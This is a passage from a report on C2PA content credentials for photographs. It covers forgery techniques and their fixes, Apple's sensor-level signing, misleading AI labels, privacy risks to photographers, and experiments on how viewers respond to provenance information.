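The value of a valid camera credential depends on how often forgers obtain one. If a share *r* of genuine photographs and a share *f* of fakes reach viewers with a valid credential, finding one multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by *r*/*f*. For example, if *r* is one in a thousand and *f* is one in a hundred thousand, the odds rise a hundredfold. For everyday fakes, *f* is probably tiny, because few forgers would bother. It could be much larger for fakes meant to swing an election or a share price, so a credential is least reliable for the pictures people most want to verify. While so few genuine photographs carry credentials, *f* might even exceed *r* for these fakes, in which case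 a credential would be evidence against the picture.

### Moving the picture after the clock has stopped

Buchanan's first forgery left one safeguard intact, the time-stamping authority. This is a separate server, and controlling a phone doesn't let anyone forge its signature. In October he got around that too. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presents a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August. The picture has a valid timestamp from hours before the draw.

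He had photographed a real ticket with other numbers, and edited the picture after the draw. The edit did not invalidate the credential because the manifest's exclusion range covered the whole file. The hard binding therefore held the hash of an empty string, the camera's signature covered that hash, and the timestamp covered the signature. Every check passed, and none of the verification tools he could find reported anything unusual. This attack alters the picture and keeps its date, the reverse of the Maryland team's attack.

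The forger has to plan ahead and needs a device that will sign a manifest the forger chooses, so the attack depends on something like the Pixel break. Krawetz had already listed the underlying weakness, large exclusion ranges, among C2PA's flaws in June 2025. Buchanan added that a signer could use one deliberately.

Validators could easily reject a file that excludes everything. Partial exclusions are harder to judge, because a validator can't readily tell harmless bytes from bytes that would change how the image looks. Banning exclusions altogether won't work either, because formats such as PNG contain checksums that the software has to correct after it inserts the signature. Buchanan recommends that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce those limits.

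### Signing at the sensor

Young and colleagues favour combining signed provenance with watermarks and secure hardware. A watermark does little about a manifest that was false when the device signed it. Secure hardware should help with that, but how much depends on which parts of the capture process it protects. On the Pixel, Google had protected the signing key but left the path from the lens to the key under the operating system's control.

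The obvious remedy is to sign earlier. In March 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich proposed a chip that signs images, video and sound inside the sensor at the moment of capture. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) somewhat overstates the design's security in its headline. Six months later Apple shipped a similar system, Reference Image, as an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). Reference Image is Apple's own system and does not implement C2PA. Apple criticises C2PA for attaching provenance after capture, which it says can let a compromise anywhere in the editing chain go unnoticed.

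Software has to reconstruct the colours and correct for the lens before raw sensor data become a viewable picture, but this processing breaks any signature made at the sensor. In Apple's system, the sensor starts up in a special mode, signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and prevents its own firmware from modifying them. A separate secure processor signs the few details that the sensor doesn't have, such as the focal length. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative. The phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which develop it into an ordinary picture and are built so that even Apple can't see the data on them. According to a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, the final signature comes from Apple's signing service, not the photographer.

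Reference Image also handles time differently. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After taking a picture, it requests another. The picture must have been taken between the two, and because both go into the signed data, nobody can swap them afterwards as the Maryland team did with C2PA's timestamps. C2PA already supports timestamps from an outside authority, so Apple is a little unfair in saying that earlier systems took the time from the device, but those timestamps only show the latest time a picture could have been taken. The earlier bound is new, and it prevents anyone from passing off an old photograph as a recent one. A phone that has been offline for a day would presumably get a much wider window.

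If the design works as described, taking over the phone's operating system, as Buchanan did, would no longer be enough to forge a signed photo. The design also concentrates trust in Apple, which makes the sensor, runs the clock, develops the picture and signs it. Apple's own account is the main evidence that the design is secure. Apple says that if the security fails, it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer.

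Buchanan predicted in August, before the launch, that Apple's control of the whole device would give it a significant advantage and might push attackers towards photographing screens. A sensor that signs all the light it captures will also sign the light from a monitor. The depth information in Sony's credentials can expose some of these pictures because a monitor is flat, and a street scene in which everything is the same distance away is suspicious.

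Flat depth data suggests a forgery but doesn't prove one, because a legitimate photograph of a document or a poster is also flat. The check also assumes that the depth data came from the lens, so a forger who could feed a camera false pixels might be able to feed it false depth as well.

### Sound signatures, misleading pictures

Even if all of this worked, a photographer could pay actors to wade through a flooded street, and the camera would correctly record the time, the place and the absence of AI. No sensor can detect that the people are acting. The signature also doesn't cover the caption someone adds when posting the picture, so a genuine photograph of a flood in one country keeps its valid credential when it is captioned as a flood in another. A reliable date and location would at least let a careful viewer catch the mismatch, which is one reason the flaws in how C2PA protects them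 matter.

Manifests can also mislead by omission. If a generated image loses its original manifest and an editing program then signs a new one that doesn't mention AI, the file can have both a valid credential suggesting ordinary human work and a watermark identifying it as synthetic. Validators read the manifest and watermark detectors read the pixels independently, so both checks can succeed. Someone who runs both will see the conflict, but it shows only that the record is incomplete or wrong. The watermark may have come from the original generator or from an AI tool used to retouch a real photograph.

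Attackers can deliberately exploit that second possibility. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a beating could use an AI editor to make an unnoticeable change to a patch of sky. The editor accurately records that it used AI, and a platform that reads this record then labels the picture accordingly. Viewers could conclude that the beating never happened, even though every signature is valid and nothing was forged.

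People were dismissing real footage as fake long before they could cite misleading AI labels as evidence. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that he and colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy capture fifteen years earlier, partly because people kept claiming that genuine footage from places such as Syria was false. Their main task was to defend real images, and a misleading AI label makes that harder.

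The same thing can happen without an attacker. In October 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's AI detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The error was in a detector rather than a signed manifest, and the evidence that the images were real comes partly from the politicians themselves.

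In November 2026, The New York Times, a co-founder of the Content Authenticity Initiative, told freelance photographers that it would not accept pictures edited in Photoshop 28.0.0 or later, according to MacTechNews' *Aufdringliche KI*. Two senior photo editors explained in an email that the program uses generative AI in ways that aren't always obvious to the user, and that the metadata might then mark the edits as AI-generated.

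## Privacy reviews and experiments with viewers

Even an accurate provenance record can compromise privacy, because anyone who gets the file can read it. The manifest may include the camera's make and model, the editing software, the time, the GPS position, and an account or a name. If a photographer crops a bystander out of a picture, the bystander's face may remain in the thumbnail inside the camera's manifest. Ordinary photo metadata already reveals much of this, but a signed location is harder to disown than an unsigned one, which anyone could have edited.

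Details that are harmless in one file can identify someone when combined with details from many others. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report that WITNESS released in Geneva in July 2026, gives the example of a state that searches a store of manifests to map an activist photographer's movements over several months.

### The filmmaker's name

The report examines seven invented cases, and Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several at length. In one, a documentary filmmaker uses production software that supports C2PA because her international distributors require it. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, using an identity extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The option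 to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. Late in production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but the file contains her name.

This scenario involves no broken cryptography or other attack. The organisation could redact her name or delete the whole credential before publishing, and a social media platform would probably strip it anyway. None of this would help if someone intercepted the file on its way to the organisation. It also might not help if her software had watermarked the clip and stored the manifest in a repository. A viewer could then use the watermark in the published copy to retrieve the original record with her name in it, through the same soft binding used to recover a newspaper's credential.

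A second scenario is harder to fix with better settings. A human rights organisation leaves all names out of its footage from a war zone, but signs it with the same tool it uses for public work under its own name. An investigator matches the tool's signature in the two sets of files. This narrows down the source, because a tool with a hundred thousand users worldwide might have only a dozen in that region that month. Redaction can't hide the match because it only removes assertions, and the software's name is in the claim and the certificate is stored with the signature. The organisation would have to remove the entire credential and lose the proof it wanted to provide.

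### Documents, ratings and real cases

For the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, Kaye and Dixon (2025) reviewed the standard in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. Between October 2023 and mid-2025 they studied the specifications and developers' public discussions, and Kaye interviewed experts who had worked closely with C2PA. They found that the standard lets people redact some but not all sensitive data, and that products can override its privacy guidance. They also found that missing provenance data can count against a file. They did not review the Conformance Program.

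C2PA had already acknowledged many of these risks. In its harm assessment, C2PA (2024) rates each possible harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact. It rates loss of anonymity "high" for severity, likelihood and impact, but rates the likelihood that governments will misuse manifest repositories to enforce restrictive speech laws as low to moderate. Several harms get "high" on all five scales, including viewers treating unmarked media as false, viewers trusting technical signals too much, and a two-tier system of trust that disadvantages small publishers.

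These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. C2PA says a taskforce assigned them internally, consulting its own experts and drawing on work by WITNESS, a coalition member. Kaye and Dixon cite C2PA's harm modelling. Agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

There seems to be no public record of a Content Credential exposing a real person. C2PA's table relies mostly on analogies, such as activists identified from Grindr data. But ordinary metadata exposed the fugitive software entrepreneur John McAfee in 2012, when Vice published a photograph of him whose GPS coordinates showed that he was in Guatemala. The lack of cases involving credentials is only mildly reassuring, because few photographs carry them and people identified this way may never learn how. SMPTE's *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance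 Systems* (2025) describes substantial weaknesses that appear when news organisations use the standard in their real workflows.

### Is it really optional?

C2PA's main reply is that nobody has to reveal anything sensitive. Its *Due Diligence Actions* points to redaction and to anonymous and pseudonymous signing. The core standard covers statements by machines, and C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* leaves human identity to other specifications, such as CAWG's, so a camera can sign a picture without naming the photographer. This separation does little for the filmmaker, whose software implements both the core standard and CAWG's specification.

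It also matters who makes these choices. The filmmaker's distributors made the first choice for her, and an employer could do the same. A government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials, which WITNESS points out would need no change to the specifications. WITNESS thinks a more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who mandates credentials without understanding what they can reveal.

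Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires a photographer's name. California's law distinguishes personal provenance data from data about the system, and bars AI providers' public detection tools from displaying personal data. But people can face pressure to opt in even without a legal requirement. Goldman (2025) notes in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* that those who don't may find their work marked as less trustworthy, and that TikTok opts its users in automatically.

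When a validator fetches a remote manifest or checks whether a certificate has been revoked, it contacts a server, which can log the viewer's IP address, the time and the file. This is partly why C2PA made revocation checks optional.

### Signing without a name

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers how people could sign without identifying themselves. Two of its examples need quite different protection. A Banksy-style artist wants the public to be able to link all the works to one pseudonym, but not to a real person. A whistleblower who signs recordings with a corporate identity wants nobody to be able to trace the recordings back to them, including the employer who issued that identity.

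A certificate under a pseudonym is enough for the artist but would not protect the whistleblower, because the same certificate appears in every file and the issuer knows who holds it. Using a new certificate for each file stops the public from linking the files to each other, but Paquin considers this hard to deploy. Google does it for photographs from the Pixel 10, so it is practical at least for a company that controls both the phone and the certificate authority, though a small newsroom would find it harder.

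Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a signer could show that an accepted authority had certified her without showing which certificate she held. The core standard accepts only X.509 certificates for signing claims, so validators would need new software to check these proofs. Hiding the certificate also conflicts with security, because if nobody can connect a forged picture to a particular certificate, nobody knows which one to revoke.

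*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes replacing an individual assertion with a zero-knowledge proof about it. For example, a proof could show that a photograph was taken in a certain region without revealing its coordinates. Someone who requested proofs about many overlapping regions could still gradually narrow down the location.

Apple's Reference Image signs in Apple's name, and the privacy question moves to the servers that develop the raw photograph. Husain and Nguyen (2026) argue in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that Apple's published safeguards can't by themselves prove that the servers retain nothing, though they have no evidence of misuse.

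### Small makers

Critics also object to the cost of joining and to a single official trust list. Goldman reports that a creator who wants full trusted status often needs a recognised certificate authority and must meet criteria that are not entirely public. C2PA says in its own assessment that niche tools may struggle to get onto the list and that the cost of tools may exclude marginalised communities.

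The Guardian Project's ProofMode is on the list, so small organisations are not completely shut out. Users can also add other trust lists, but a small maker gains little from this if the large platforms use only the official one. Nobody seems to have counted how many makers gave up because of the fees or the paperwork.

There is no easy remedy, because the security researchers and small makers want opposite things. Independent code reviews, which the Maryland team found missing from the Conformance Program, would make the list more trustworthy. But someone would have to pay for them, and a fee that is trivial for Google could stop a volunteer project.

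### What viewers make of a provenance panel

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports the main early experiment on full provenance information. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, some of whom worked at Adobe, recruited 595 people in the US and UK and measured how provenance details changed participants' trust in visual social media posts and their judgments of the posts' accuracy.

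The provenance details often made people doubt deceptive media, especially when they showed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest posts. They tended to confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. This is a serious problem because merely resizing an image can invalidate its credential, and it supports the Microsoft team's advice to show the public only high-confidence results.

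The confusion the study found makes it likely that viewers will mistake a valid credential for proof that the content is true, though the study does not show that they do. Promotion may encourage this mistake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says that C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. In January 2026, Young and colleagues were still calling on C2PA to push for display standards based on research.

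### What a plain "AI" label does

More of the recent experiments test a simple "AI" label than a provenance panel, which tells viewers much more. Their results don't apply directly to a panel showing that a camera took a picture.

In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or to no label. The labels made people more likely to believe that content was AI-generated, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims accompanying the media, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on how willing people said they were to engage.

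Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested how labels affect belief in true and false claims with more than 1,300 people in the US and EU. Labels on AI-generated images made false claims less credible, as intended, but also made true claims less credible. Once some images carried labels, participants also found false claims more credible when they came with unlabelled human-made images, apparently because they took the missing label as a sign of reliability. Since platforms miss many AI-generated images, people could trust those unlabelled images more too.

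Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" reduced its perceived accuracy about a third as much as labelling it "false". In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The video influenced some participants' judgments even when they accepted a warning that it was fake.

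These studies measure how people respond to a mark that researchers have put in front of them, but not how many would notice it while scrolling. If one viewer in ten noticed a label in a real feed, its average effect across all viewers would be about a tenth of its effect on those who noticed it. Sessions of a few minutes are also too short to show whether people learn over months what a credential means or stop paying attention to it. Participants' stated intentions may not match what they do, either. Studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label, which would give creators a reason to leave it off.

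### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that convincing fakes give to people who want to dismiss real evidence. For example, a politician caught on video can say that AI made the footage. RAND, an American research institute, argued in June 2025 that provenance technology may strengthen this tactic, because the politician can also point to a missing credential.

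Experiments give mixed evidence that politicians gain support by falsely calling real reports misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of political scandals and then saw a politician's response. False claims of misinformation raised support for the politician when the report was text, but were largely ineffective against video. The data were collected before convincing AI video was widespread, so the video result may no longer hold. The experiments also did not test the effect of missing credentials.

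A valid credential should make a signed recording harder to dismiss, but as signing spreads, unsigned recordings should become easier to dismiss. How much extra suspicion is justified depends on who made the recording. If forgers always strip credentials, as assumed earlier, and 90% of press photographers' genuine pictures arrive with them, a missing credential raises the odds of a fake tenfold. If only 1% of genuine videos from refugees' phones arrive with credentials, a missing one raises the odds by only about 1%. Someone who falsely calls a refugee's video fake therefore benefits when the audience judges it by the standard for press photographs.

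*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that the International Criminal Court cannot reject evidence merely because it lacks a credential when witnesses, victims or journalists recorded it on ordinary devices in a conflict zone.
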